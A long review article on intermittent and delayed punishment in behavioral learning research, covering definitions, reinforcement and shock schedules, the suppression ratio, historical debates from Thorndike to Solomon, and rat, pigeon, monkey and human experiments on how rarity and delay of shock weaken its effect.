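# Intermittent and delayed punishment in behavioral learning research

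## What is punishment, and how is its effect measured?

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a consequence of a response that lowers the later rate of that response. A response is any behavior an experimenter can count, such as a lever press. Punishment is intermittent when it follows only some responses, as when police stop few of the drivers who speed. It is delayed when it comes well after the response, as when a parent scolds a child in the evening for breaking a vase at noon. Outside the laboratory, punishment is usually intermittent and often delayed. Psychologists have run experiments on both kinds since the 1940s and 1950s, mostly with rats and pigeons. The usual summary is that intermittent or delayed punishment suppresses behavior weakly and briefly. Much evidence supports this, though there are exceptions. The experiments may also be relevant to machine learning, where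 a developer might penalize a system only when a detector flags its misbehavior.

In behavioral research, punishment occurs when a consequence makes the behavior it follows less frequent. It need not involve retribution or pain. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a review of criticisms of applied behavior analysis (the use of learning principles in treatment), gives the example of a driver who takes up two parking spaces and hears a passerby call it inconsiderate. If the driver takes up two spaces less often from then on, the remark was a punisher, the term for the consequence itself. If the driver's parking doesn't change, the remark was not a punisher. By the same reasoning, a court fine that changes nobody's conduct is not punishment in this sense.

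An electric shock also counts as a punisher only if it reduces the behavior it follows. An animal can detect a weak shock without pressing a lever any less, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) point out in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*. In *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking* (2026), researchers shocked rats on a random half of their presses on a lever that could also switch on a cue light. Shocks of 0.1 and 0.2 milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere) did not change the rats' behavior, so they were not punishers for these rats. The later runs used only shocks of 0.3 to 0.5 milliamperes.

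If punishment is defined by its effect, asking whether it works is meaningless, because anything that fails to reduce responding doesn't count as punishment. The more useful question is which events, at what strength and under what conditions, reduce which responses and for how long. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, defined punishment only by its procedure, an unpleasant stimulus that depends on a response, because its reported effects ranged from strong suppression to increased responding. Most theorists preferred to identify an unpleasant stimulus by whether an animal would learn to escape it. Church noted that few of them tested this, and that some pigeon experiments used shocks lasting less than a tenth of a second, which a bird could hardly learn to escape.

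The behaviorist B. F. Skinner defined punishment by what the experimenter does. Nathan Azrin and William Holz, who ran many of the classic pigeon experiments, defined it in 1966 by its effect on behavior, and their usage prevailed. Duarte (2014), in *Caracterização das pesquisas sobre punição publicadas no Journal of the Experimental Analysis*, an undergraduate thesis from São Paulo, reviewed 148 articles on punishment in the field's main laboratory journal and judged 134 of them closer to Azrin and Holz's definition than to Skinner's. Only 26 stated a definition, so the classification rests largely on Duarte's reading of how each article used the word.

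Punishment is positive when it adds something and negative when it takes something away. The terms do not mean good and bad. A shock, a puff of air or a bitter taste in the drinking water is positive punishment when it follows a response and reduces it. The loss of money or of access to food is negative punishment when it does the same. Readers often confuse negative punishment with negative reinforcement, but reinforcement raises the rate of a response. A rat that presses a lever more often because each press switches off a shock is showing negative reinforcement.

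### The standard experiment

The usual apparatus is a small chamber with a food dispenser and either a lever for a rat to press or a lit disc, called a key, for a pigeon to peck. In the first stage, a hungry animal learns that the response brings food, and the experimenter waits until it responds at a steady rate, called the baseline. In the second stage, the response still brings food but also brings a brief shock, often through the metal bars of the floor. Church describes how one rat might react. On the first punished trial, it presses the lever, squeaks, jumps back and then eats its food. Some trials later, it moves toward the lever but stops before pressing it.

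*Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala* (2021) describes a recent version. Rats learned to press two levers, each of which delivered food at intervals averaging 30 seconds. The experimenters presented the levers in turn, for five minutes at a time. Then every tenth press on one lever also produced a 0.4-milliampere shock. Over six sessions, the rats pressed the punished lever far less than the other. Their pressing on the punished lever dropped and later rose slightly, while their pressing on the other lever increased.

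The food stays in place for a reason. A response that has earned food will fade if the food simply stops. Psychologists call both the withholding of the reward and the decline that follows it extinction. An experimenter who introduced shock and stopped the food on the same day would see the rat give up pressing and could not tell which change was responsible. Richard Solomon, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, described just such a procedure as his sample punishment experiment. In Solomon, in *Punishment*, the text of an address he gave in 1963, a rat that has learned to run down an alley for food meets shock in the alley and finds the food gone. It soon stays in the start box. This is a fair illustration of an animal learning to stay put, but it is no measure of what the shock did. Church gave the four possible combinations separate names:

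| | No shock | Shock for the response |
|---|---|---|
| **Food for the response** | regular training | punishment-training |
| **No food** | regular extinction | punishment-extinction |

Comparing the two cells of the top row isolates the effect of shock on a response that is still reinforced. The bottom row shows whether shock speeds up a decline that is already under way. Much of the early pessimism about punishment came from bottom-row experiments. The top row is also more like ordinary life, where speeding still gets a driver home sooner when police are on the road.

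Negative punishment can look much like extinction because the animal goes without food in both. Under negative punishment, the animal loses food only if it responds, whereas under extinction it gets no food whether it responds or not.

Even when presses still earn food, a fall in pressing can have more than one cause. A shock in a small box can make a rat afraid of the box, and a frightened rat presses less whether or not its presses cause the shock. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues therefore regard a fall in pressing alone as insufficient evidence of punishment, and they recommend adding a second, unpunished response, as the 2021 experiment did. Fear reduces both responses and tends to be strongest in the early sessions, whereas learning that one response brings shock reduces only that response. An older check gives a second group of animals the same shocks at times unrelated to their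 behavior. William Estes found in 1944 that such shocks could suppress pressing as much as shocks that depended on it, but when Church surveyed the experiments of the following two decades, he concluded that shock suppresses a response more when the response produces it.

### Schedules

A schedule is the rule that determines which responses have a consequence. Under continuous punishment, every instance of the behavior is punished, as when a hot pan burns the hand each time someone grabs it. A schedule is intermittent if only some instances are punished.

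On a ratio schedule, punishment depends on the number of responses. If a football league suspends a player after every fifth yellow card, the schedule is fixed-ratio 5 (FR 5). If the number of cards varied from one suspension to the next but averaged five, the schedule would be variable-ratio 5 (VR 5).

In an interval schedule, the punisher follows the first response after a certain time has passed, and earlier responses go unpunished. For example, a parent might scold a child for swearing, ignore any swearing for the next hour, and then scold again at the first swear word after that. This is a fixed-interval schedule if the wait is always an hour, and a variable-interval schedule, written VI 60 min, if the wait varies around an average of an hour.

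Slowing down spares an animal more shocks on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule. Suppose a rat presses 60 times a minute. On an FR 10 schedule it receives six shocks a minute, and if it slows to 30 presses it receives three. On a VI 30-second schedule it receives about two shocks a minute at either speed, because the shocks are limited by elapsed time, and it would have to nearly stop pressing before the number fell much. The share of presses that bring shock also changes with the rat's speed on the interval schedule, from about one in 30 at the faster rate to one in 15 at the slower, while on the ratio schedule it stays at one in ten. A statement that an experimenter punished "some" responses is therefore incomplete without the schedule. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues advise ratio schedules for researchers who want an animal to learn quickly that its own response causes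 the shock.

Food and shock can follow different schedules. In the 2021 experiment, rats worked on a VI 30-second schedule for food and an FR 10 schedule for shock. If both followed the same schedule, each shock would come just before a pellet, and the animal could learn to treat shock as a sign of food, which would weaken its effect as a punisher.

### The suppression ratio

Animals differ a great deal in how fast they respond, so a raw count says little about how much a punisher did. A common measure is the suppression ratio, which divides the responses in the test period by the sum of the responses in the baseline period and the test period, with the two periods equally long:

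suppression ratio = test responses ÷ (baseline responses + test responses)

A rat that presses 100 times in a baseline session and 25 times in a session with shock has a ratio of 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2. If the shock makes no difference, the ratio is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5, and if the rat stops pressing altogether, it is 0. Values above 0.5, which do occur, mean that the animal responded more than before. Lower numbers mean stronger punishment, but the ratio does not fall in proportion to responding. A rat that halves its pressing scores 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33, rather than 0.25. Some papers instead report the test rate as a proportion of baseline, which is 0.25 for the first rat and 1 when responding does not change.

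A second lever that never brings shock can also help separate punishment from fear. If the same rat drops from 100 presses to 60 on that lever, its ratio there is 60 ÷ 160, or about 0.38. The rat is presumably somewhat afraid of the chamber in general, and the gap between 0.38 and its ratio of 0.2 on the punished lever is the part specific to the punished response.

Group averages can hide differences between animals. An average suppression ratio of 0.25 could come from a group in which every rat slowed to a third of its baseline, or from one in which half the rats stopped and the other half did not slow at all. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a large study in which rats that all received shock of the same constant intensity fell into two clusters, one sensitive and the other not. Raising the intensity step by step reduced the differences between rats.

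### How opinion changed

Edward Thorndike, whose experiments on animal learning founded much of this field, held in 1913 that reward strengthens a response and an annoying consequence weakens it. By the early 1930s he had given up the second claim. Church quotes his later conclusion about the connection between a situation and a response: "punishing it weakened it little or not at all." Thorndike now thought that an unpleasant consequence acts indirectly, for instance by frightening the learner or making it jump back and do something else.

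Skinner arrived at a similar view from a rat experiment reported in 1938. He stopped rewarding the rats with food for pressing a lever (extinction), and for a short while the lever slapped their paws when they pressed. Pressing slowed, then rose above the usual rate for extinction, and the total number of presses before the rats gave up was the same as without the slaps. Skinner generalized boldly from this result. A character in his utopian novel *Walden Two* (1948) says that punishment does not work in the long run, and Skinner added in his 1953 textbook that the temporary gain was not worth the side effects.

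Solomon called this belief a legend. He argued that contrary evidence had existed all along, including a 1927 experiment in which rats learned to tell two visual signals apart faster and more reliably when wrong choices brought shock than when right choices brought food. He suspected that the legend, together with some softheartedness, had kept psychologists from studying punishment between about 1930 and 1955. Toward the end of the address, he admitted that he had overstated some of his conclusions.

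Solomon's main argument was that the effect of punishment depends on its intensity. He reported that as shock rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, the same procedure can produce arousal with no suppression, a temporary dip followed by full recovery, a partial and lasting reduction, or a complete stop with no observed recovery. Thorndike's punishers were mostly mild, often no more than being told "wrong", and Skinner's was a slap from a lever, so neither man had seen the effects of strong punishers.

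A 1966 experiment, whose abstract is reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, delivered both food and shock on variable-interval schedules. Shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 milliamperes had little or no effect, while shocks of 0.6 milliamperes stopped responding almost completely in nearly every case. These figures are not directly comparable across laboratories. In the 2021 experiment, 0.4 milliamperes on every tenth press was enough to suppress responding, but the schedules differed. Solomon mentions that the strain of rat also matters, with albino rats more resistant than hooded ones.

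One of Skinner's arguments was harder to settle by using stronger shocks. Responding often returns when punishment stops, and he took this as a sign that punishment is not the mirror image of reward. Duarte reports that Charles Catania, another behavior analyst, replied that the effects of reward also vanish once the reward stops. An article whose abstract IFP (2022), a research digest at New York University, reposted also disputes the contrast. It accepts that punishment often has temporary effects, but attributes the supposed difference to a mistaken belief that reward strengthens behavior directly.

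The burst of research did not last. Of the articles that Duarte counted in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* from 1959 to 2013, 58 percent had appeared by 1973. Of the 144 experimental articles, 55 studied pigeons, 35 rats, 24 people and 12 monkeys, and 88 used shock. Azrin and Holz's institution, Anna State Hospital, accounted for 17 articles, far more than any other. These figures cover one journal, but *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, a 2023 commentary defending shock as a treatment, also says that interest in punishment research has dwindled, leaving gaps in theory and data. The use of shock in the journal fell steeply after 1983, at a time when, by one researcher's account, an editor was asking for an end to high intensities. From 1990 the most common punishers there were losses of money or points, and from 2000 the most common subjects were people.

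## How much weaker is punishment that follows only some responses?

The standard experiment on this question is Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963), *Fixed-ratio punishment*, which let hungry pigeons earn food by pecking a key and shocked them after every nth peck. Food became available every two minutes on average, on a variable-interval schedule. Kling (1970), in *Punishment Correlations in a Multiple Schedule*, lists the values of n as 1, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000. Some later summaries misdescribe the procedure. Behaviorist Book Club's *Fixed-ratio punishment*, for instance, describes rats pressing a lever and receiving a shock on every tenth press.

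A pigeon that pecks 50 times a minute makes 3,000 pecks in an hour. At that rate, it would receive 3,000 shocks if shock followed every peck, 30 if it followed every 100th peck (about one for each meal), and three if it followed every 1,000th.

When the shocks began, the birds pecked slowly after each one and sped up as they neared the next. Over time they settled at an even pace that was slower than before punishment. A bird that counted its pecks would have done the reverse of the initial pattern, because when every hundredth peck is shocked, the first peck after a shock is safe and the hundredth always brings another. The even pace surprised the experimenters because it went against some plausible theories, and it held regardless of the shock intensity, the ratio or the birds' hunger. It suggests that the pigeons did not track their position in the count, so a fixed ratio was probably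 much like a variable one to them, with a small risk attached to every peck.

Intermittent punishment suppressed pecking more slowly and less completely than continuous punishment. According to Kling's account, continuous shock held pecking down for as long as it lasted, whereas under intermittent shock pecking gradually rose again while the shocks continued. This experiment fits the usual summary of intermittent punishment well. But shock intensity, the punishment ratio and hunger each greatly changed the overall rate of pecking, and hungrier birds slowed less. There is therefore no single figure for how much weaker intermittent punishment is.

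The supply of food also affects how much punishment reduces responding. Kling describes an experiment, published by Church and Raymond in 1967, in which one group of rats earned food every five minutes on average and another every 12 seconds. Church and Raymond then punished both groups' presses with shock on the same variable-interval schedule, averaging two minutes. The rats that earned food less often slowed more. A year later, Holz reported a result that seemed to contradict this. He gave animals two keys, one of which produced food about four times as often as the other, and punished every response on both. Shock reduced responding on the two keys in the same proportion.

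Holz argued that the difference came from the number of shocks per meal. In his own experiment, that number was similar on both keys. In Church and Raymond's, a rat that ate every five minutes took about two and a half shocks per meal, while a rat that ate every 12 seconds took about one shock per ten meals. If Holz was right, the effect of punishment depends on how often responses bring food as well as how often they bring shock.

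### Similar numbers of shocks, unequal suppression

In 1966, Camp, Raymond and Church compared interval and ratio punishment in 24 rats. The two groups received similar numbers of shocks, an average of 3.4 a session on the interval schedule and 4.4 on the ratio schedule, but pressing fell much more in the interval group. The mean suppression ratio was 0.049 for the interval group, which corresponds to about 5 percent of baseline responding, and 0.211 for the ratio group, or about 27 percent.

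Camp, Raymond and Church's main candidate explanations were the share of responses punished and the link between response rate and shock rate. The share differed far more between the groups than the number of shocks did. If both groups had pressed 600 times a session before punishment, the interval rats would have pressed about 31 times a session under punishment, and their 3.4 shocks would have punished about one press in nine. The ratio rats would have pressed about 160 times, and their 4.4 shocks would have punished about one press in 36. The figure of 600 is invented, but the gap would be fourfold at any starting rate the two groups shared.

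The problem with this explanation is that the share of presses that bring shock depends partly on the suppression. On an interval schedule, the two may reinforce each other, because shock slows the rat's pressing, slower pressing raises the share, and the higher share slows pressing further. On a ratio schedule the share is fixed, so this feedback does not occur.

If rats simply weighed what they could gain by slowing down, the ratio group should have slowed more, since slowing down spares a rat more shocks on a ratio schedule. The link between response rate and shock rate could still help to explain why it didn't. A ratio rat that slows down gets longer stretches without shock, during which its fear may fade and it may start pressing more again. An interval rat that has nearly stopped will probably be shocked soon after it returns to the lever, since a shock has usually come due while it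 was away.

Some of the interval group's decline may also have been general fear of the chamber rather than punishment of the response.

### When slowing down does not pay

Interval punishment can also fail completely. Kaufman (1966), in *Intermittent punishment of responding maintained by variable ratio reinforcement*, studied five female college students whose responses earned rewards on a variable-ratio schedule. Some daily sessions had no shock, some had shock for every response, and some had shock on a variable-interval schedule, with average intervals from 0.8 to 15 seconds. In three of the women, shock strong enough to stop all responding when it followed every response had no effect when delivered on any of the interval schedules. Only one woman slowed partially; otherwise the women either responded as before or stopped altogether.

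Kaufman explained this all-or-none pattern by the rewards that slowing down would have lost. Suppose a woman responds 120 times a minute, earns a reward for every 20 responses on average, and is shocked on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds. She earns six rewards a minute and takes a little under six shocks. If she halves her speed, she earns three rewards and still takes about five and a half shocks. To cut the shocks by about half, she would have to slow to about six responses a minute, earning a reward only once every three or four minutes. Partial slowing loses too many rewards for the shocks it avoids, so the sensible choices are to carry on or to stop.

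The explanation is weaker for the shortest interval. With shocks due every 0.8 seconds on average, a woman responding at the same speed would have received about 46 shocks a minute, and more than a third of her responses would have brought shock. Halving her speed would have prevented more than a quarter of the shocks. Surprisingly, this schedule had no effect on three women who stopped responding completely when every response brought shock, though with only five subjects this result is tentative.

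Interval food, which most of the animal experiments used, changes the calculation. A rat that presses half as often on a variable-interval schedule averaging a minute still collects nearly all of its food, because the food waits for the next press. The table shows what an animal gains and loses when it cuts a brisk rate of responding in half:

| Schedule of reward | Schedule of shock | Rewards after halving the rate | Shocks after halving the rate |
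|---|---|---|---|
| interval | ratio | nearly the same | half as many |
| interval | interval | nearly the same | nearly the same |
| ratio | interval | half as many | nearly the same |
| ratio | ratio | half as many | half as many |

Azrin's pigeons received food on an interval schedule and shock on a ratio schedule, so they had the most to gain from pecking slowly. They still pecked much faster than they would have if they had cared only about avoiding shock without losing food. At one peck every ten seconds, a pigeon on a two-minute food schedule would lose less than a tenth of its meals. This kind of calculation explains the students' behavior well, the pigeons' behavior less well, and the difference between Camp, Raymond and Church's two groups of rats poorly.

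### When occasional shocks speed responding up

Sometimes animals respond faster when some of their responses bring shock. For her doctoral dissertation, *Paradoxical effects of shock*, Long (2009) reviewed 26 articles on shock and response rate and found increases in seven. In most of the seven, shock came on a variable-interval schedule or followed only those responses that came after a long pause. Most of the experiments that showed decreases used fixed ratios. The shocks that raised response rates were usually weak, but weak shocks often had no effect or lowered responding.

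In Filby and Appel (1966), one of the seven articles, rats almost stopped pressing at 0.6 milliamperes. Food and shock followed separate variable-interval schedules with the same average interval, which was 30, 60 or 180 seconds depending on the group. Long reports that the 30-second group pressed faster than before at both 0.2 and 0.4 milliamperes, the 60-second group pressed faster only at 0.2, and the 180-second group slowed at both. Because the groups differed in how often they received both food and shock, the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

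In a 1968 experiment on fixed-interval punishment, Appel had all the rats press for milk on the same variable-interval schedule, averaging 60 seconds. In one group, shock followed every press. In the other four, it followed the first press after a fixed interval of 10, 30, 60 or 120 seconds. Appel raised the shock intensity in eight steps from 0.05 to 0.8 milliamperes. At 0.05 milliamperes, every group except the 120-second group pressed faster than before. At 0.1 milliamperes, only the 30-second and 60-second groups did, and from 0.2 milliamperes upward all five groups slowed.

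The usual rule held over most of this range. According to Appel's abstract, reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, the 33 rats pressed less when shocks were stronger and when they were more frequent. Pressing also declined during the 30-minute punishment sessions. The rats stopped completely after fewer shocks when the shocks were stronger.

#### Which pauses bring the shock

The main explanation for the increases concerns the pause between one response and the next, which researchers call the interresponse time. An animal's response rate depends entirely on the average length of these pauses. An average of two seconds means 30 responses a minute, and an average of three seconds means 20. If shock makes long pauses rarer, the response rate has to rise.

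A variable-interval schedule is more likely to punish a long pause than a short one, because more time has passed in which a shock could fall due. If a shock is equally likely to fall due at any moment, then the chance that a response brings shock after a pause of t seconds, on a schedule with an average interval of T seconds, is

chance of shock = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where e is about 2.718. With an average interval of 30 seconds, a peck half a second after the last one brings shock about 1.7 percent of the time. A peck after a ten-second pause brings shock about 28 percent of the time. A variable-ratio 10 schedule punishes one peck in ten regardless of the pause.

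*Molecular contingencies in schedules of intermittent punishment* (Arbuckle and Lattal, 1992) tested whether this difference matters. Pigeons pecked for food on a variable-interval schedule averaging three minutes. In some conditions, shock came on an ordinary variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. In others, the experimenters adjusted the shock schedule so that a peck after a long pause was little more likely to bring shock than a peck after a short one. They expected only the ordinary schedule to make long pauses less frequent, but both schedules did so equally. According to Long, the birds also pecked faster on both schedules than they had without shock. Arbuckle and Lattal suggested that the ordinary schedule, which came first, had changed the birds' habits so lastingly that it hid the effect of the adjusted schedule. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation only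 after seeing the results.

Their other experiment gave a clearer result. Shocking only pecks that followed short pauses made short pauses less common, and shocking only pecks that followed long pauses made long pauses less common. But the pecking rate did not change consistently from bird to bird. A bird can replace one kind of pause with another and still peck at the same rate, so an experimenter who looks only at the overall rate could conclude that the shock had no effect.

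Galbicka and Branch (1981) had made a better comparison, with squirrel monkeys that pressed a lever for food. In one condition, about a third of the presses that followed a long pause brought a shock to the tail. At first a pause counted as long if it was among the longest tenth, so about one press in 30 brought shock. In the other condition, one press in 30 brought shock on average, whatever the pause before it. The monkeys pressed faster in the first condition and slower in the second. They pressed faster still when the experimenters counted more pauses as long.

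In an abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, two ways of delivering shock changed response rates in opposite directions, although the same share of presses was shocked in each. Shocking presses that followed long pauses made long pauses rarer and short ones more common, which raised the response rate. Shocking presses without regard to pauses made short pauses rarer, which lowered the rate, probably because animals on most food schedules respond in quick succession, so most of the shocks follow short pauses. The shocks were 1.0 milliampere, which is not weak for a rat, so response rates can rise even when the shock isn't weak.

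Sizemore and Maxwell (1985) shocked every press that a rat made after a pause of more than eight seconds. The rats pressed faster at 0.1 and 0.2 milliamperes and stopped altogether at 0.3 and 0.4. In a second experiment, only presses after pauses of eight to 12 seconds brought shock. The rats again pressed faster at 0.1 milliamperes, but at higher intensities they slowed without stopping. One reason may be that in the first experiment, a rat that had paused for more than eight seconds was certain to be shocked at its next press, while in the second it could wait until 12 seconds had passed and then press safely.

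Long extended this work with 16 rats, four in each of four experiments, that pressed for food on a variable-interval schedule averaging 40 seconds. She shocked presses that followed long pauses in two experiments and presses that followed short pauses in the other two, raising the intensity from 0.05 to 0.4 or 0.8 milliamperes. At intensities up to 0.4 milliamperes, shocking presses after long pauses tended to make the rats press faster. Shocking presses after short pauses usually made them press more slowly. At 0.8 milliamperes, the rats stopped responding completely when shocked for presses after long pauses, but not when shocked for presses after short pauses. A rat shocked only for quick presses could still press slowly and collect its food without being shocked.

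She concluded that punishment acts on pauses, and that response rate can rise because the shock follows a long pause and makes such pauses rarer. A sceptic could object, with some justification, that redefining the response can explain away any failure of punishment. But the pause account makes a testable prediction about which pauses should become rarer, and those pauses did become rarer in her experiments and most of the others. Her evidence is limited by small groups and short exposure to each condition, five sessions at most.

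The account does not explain every increase. When every press brought shock in Appel's experiment, no kind of pause was more likely than another to end in shock, yet the rats pressed faster at 0.05 milliamperes. The shock may have aroused the rats without suppressing their pressing, an effect Solomon described for very weak shocks. A weak shock may also affect only the pause just before it, while a strong one affects a whole run of pauses, both short and long. Several experimenters have proposed this difference to explain why strong shocks nearly always lower response rates. Long thought the explanation was plausible but still needed a direct test.

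### Bursts

Animals under intermittent punishment often respond in bursts, several responses in rapid succession. In 1981 Lande, in *An interresponse time analysis of variable-ratio punishment*, described bursts in pigeons that pecked for food on a variable-interval schedule averaging 60 seconds and received shock after every tenth peck on average. He raised the shock step by step from 4 milliamperes toward 16, until a bird stopped pecking or pecked erratically, and gave one bird shocks of 2.5 milliamperes as well. (Figures for pigeons are not comparable with those for rats.)

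According to Long, seven of the 12 pigeons pecked faster than before at one or more intensities. This happened at 2.5 milliamperes in the only bird that received it, at 4 in three birds, at 5 in two, at 6 in four and at 8 in one, with some birds speeding up at more than one level. All the birds pecked more slowly at 10 milliamperes or more. Lande found that very short pauses had become more common and traced the faster pecking to them.

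These bursts added many shocks and hardly any food. On a food schedule averaging 60 seconds, a peck that comes a third of a second after another has about one chance in 180 of earning food that the earlier peck did not. On a variable-ratio 10 shock schedule, the same peck has one chance in ten of bringing shock. The pause account does not easily explain the bursts either, since a ratio schedule does not selectively punish long pauses. When shock came regardless of the pause, Galbicka and Branch's monkeys became less likely to make short pauses, whereas Lande's pigeons became more likely to make very short ones. Long suggests that such shock spreads the pauses out, making the usual ones less common and the range wider, which would allow both more very short pauses and more long ones.

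After finding the strongest shock at which a bird would still peck, Lande made the shock rarer. It followed one peck in 100 on average, then one in 400, then one in 800, before he returned by the same steps to one in ten. Long reports that the birds pecked more slowly at all of the leaner ratios. Shock strong enough to nearly stop a pigeon's pecking can thus keep it slow even when only one peck in several hundred is punished. This is an important exception to the idea that punishment must be frequent to work, though the birds had already received the same shocks on the denser schedule.

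Bursts made more sense in Appel's rats. Most of them received shock on fixed-interval schedules, so no press could bring another shock for a set time after the last one. At low and moderate intensities, the rats pressed in bursts just after each shock, when pressing was safest. They often also pressed faster as the next shock approached, which an animal timing the shocks would not do. This resembled the early behavior of Azrin's pigeons.

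### Shock as a sign of food

Response rates can also rise because the shock has become a signal. In a 1962 experiment that Kling describes, Holz and Azrin rewarded responses on a fixed-interval schedule and punished them in only one part of the interval. Responding fell when they punished all responses in the first three quarters or in the third quarter alone, but rose when they punished all responses in the last quarter. Shock came shortly before food only in the last quarter, so there it was a good sign that food was near.

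Logan had reported a similar result in 1960 with rats running down an alley. In one group, a rat received food and shock together only if it ran faster than a set speed, which Logan chose so that the two fastest of its six daily runs qualified. These rats ran faster than rats that never received shock. Logan thought the shock immediately signaled to a rat that it had run fast enough. The shocked rats also kept running longer than the others after he stopped the food.

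## How much does delay weaken punishment?

In Azrin, Holz and Hake's experiment, a pigeon felt each shock at the moment it pecked, however rare the shocks were. Many consequences come later, such as a hangover the next morning or a speeding fine that may arrive two weeks after the journey. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, wrote in 1924 that it was "ridiculous" to expect an evening beating to cure a child of what it did in the morning. Laboratory work with animals largely supports him, since a delay of a few seconds can weaken a punisher. The results for people are more mixed, partly because a reminder or an explanation can connect an act with a consequence that comes hours later.

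### The delay gradient

A delay gradient is a curve that shows how the effect of a consequence falls as the time since the response grows. Leon Kamin published one for punishment in rats in 1959. In 1967 Camp, Raymond and Church shocked rats at delays of up to 30 seconds after a lever press, and found that the sooner the shock came, the less the rats pressed. Baron, Kaufman and Fazzini reported in 1969 that delay also weakens punishment in rats that press a lever to postpone shock rather than to earn food.

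Moffitt (1982), *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, a review written for a US study of juvenile justice, cites a 1969 survey in which Church found that a punisher's effect shrinks rapidly as the delay after the response grows from zero to five seconds. Moffitt also quotes Azrin's 1966 conclusion from experiments with longer delays. Delayed shock suppressed responding as much as immediate shock during the first hour, but responding then recovered under delayed shock, often completely, while immediate shock kept it down indefinitely. The equal suppression in the first hour may reflect initial fear of the chamber, which does not require the shock to follow the response closely.

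In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024), rats pressed a lever for sweet food and received increasingly strong shocks, either immediately or after a delay, until they gave up. Without shock, they pressed about 122 times a session. With immediate shock, they gave up after about 22 presses, and a three-second delay made no reliable difference. They made about 48 presses with a six-second delay and about 51 with a 12-second delay. The strongest shock they would accept rose more than eightfold, from 0.97 millicoulombs with no delay to 8.17 with a 12-second delay. Millicoulombs measure electric charge, which depends on both the current and how long it flows.

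Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, gave rats a choice. One lever delivered a single food pellet, and the other delivered three pellets and a shock of 0.35 milliamperes. The food always came at once. Each session had six blocks of trials. In the first block, the shock came immediately, and in the next four it came after 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The last block had no shock. Each block began with two trials that offered only one lever, so that the rats could learn the current delay, followed by ten free choices. Ten males and ten females trained for about 30 sessions before the experimenters compared their choices:

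| Delay before the shock | Males: choice of three pellets | Females: choice of three pellets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| no shock | 83% | 45% |

Averaged over all 20 rats, an immediate shock cut the choice of the larger reward by about 51 percentage points compared with the last block. A shock after eight seconds cut it by 26 points, about half as much, and a shock after 16 seconds cut it by only four. This decline is more gradual than the one in Church's survey. Long training may explain some of the difference, and so may the trial structure, because a rat made one choice and then could not press again during the delay.

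The last block is an imperfect baseline. Three of the females never chose the three pellets, even after the shock had stopped, so the 45 percent figure for females probably still reflects the earlier shocks. The delays also came in the same order every day, and a rat might choose the larger reward more often as a session goes on for some other reason, such as growing used to the shock.

Liley, Gabriel and Simon (2022), in *Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex and Basolateral Amygdala Regulate Sensitivity to Delayed Punishment*, ran the blocks in reverse for some rats, starting with no shock and ending with immediate shock. These rats moved away from the shocked lever as the delay shortened, so the order of the blocks cannot explain the gradient. But this experiment is weaker evidence that the gradient exists than the 2019 experiment, which used one shock intensity for all rats. In 2022, the experimenters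 adjusted the shock for each rat until its choices sloped in the expected direction, so every rat in the final sample was bound to show a gradient. Fitting the shock to each rat may also explain why males and females did not differ reliably in the 2022 experiment.

### A late shock may only frighten

Cohen (1968) varied shock intensity and delay together in rats. An immediate shock of about 0.20 milliamperes was enough to suppress responding, but shocks delayed by 7, 14 or 28 seconds all had to be about 0.50 milliamperes. If delay simply weakened a shock, the longer delays should have required stronger shocks than the seven-second delay did.

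The 0.50 milliampere figure is close to the level, about 0.49 milliamperes, at which shocks unrelated to the animal's behavior begin to suppress responding. This suggests that the rat does not connect a shock seven seconds late with its response. Such a shock can still make the rat afraid of the chamber if it is strong enough. An immediate shock can suppress responding at less than half that strength because the rat learns which act causes it.

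This reading depends on comparing shock figures from different procedures, and a second, unpunished lever tests for general fear more directly. In the 2019 choice task, rats did avoid the shocked lever at delays of more than seven seconds. They chose it 38 percent of the time on average when the shock came eight seconds late, against 64 percent when there was no shock. Fear of the chamber cannot explain that difference. So a rat can connect a response with a shock that comes eight seconds later, at least after weeks of training with one clearly marked choice per trial. Cohen's result may apply when the connection is harder to detect.

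### Why lateness matters

When punishment is delayed, other behavior occurs between the response and the punisher. If a rat presses a lever every three seconds and each shock comes 28 seconds after the press that produces it, the rat presses nine more times during the delay, and the shock comes one second after the last of those presses. To the rat, the shock might belong to the latest press, to an earlier one, or to whatever it did in between. Because the rat has often just pressed again when the shock comes, a long scheduled delay can be short in practice. This may be one reason why delayed shock still has some effect on animals that respond quickly.

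Moffitt gives the example of a boy who steals a car, enjoys the drive, takes a busy street with many police on it, cooperates with the officer who stops him, and later pays a fine. Taking the busy street and cooperating both happen closer to the fine than the theft does. If people learned as rats do, the fine would make him less likely to cooperate with the police and less likely to take a busy street the next time he stole a car. Nobody would expect quite that outcome, because the boy knows what the fine is for. The example shows how much the effect of a delayed punishment depends on that understanding.

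Most misconduct is rewarded immediately, and the reward strengthens the act before punishment can weaken it. A driver, for example, enjoys the drive long before the fine arrives. Moffitt reports that punishing an early step in a chain of acts, such as the steps that lead up to a theft, works much better than punishing the completed act. Early punishment comes before the reward and also shortens the delay.

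Delay also weakens punishment when the punishment comes before the reward. In *The effect of delay of punishment on choice behavior*, Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins (1970) trained 24 rats to press two bars for food that came 30 seconds after the press. They then shocked each rat for pressing the bar it preferred. Some rats received the shock immediately and others 24 seconds later, which was still six seconds before the food. The rats shocked late moved away from their preferred bar significantly less than those shocked immediately.

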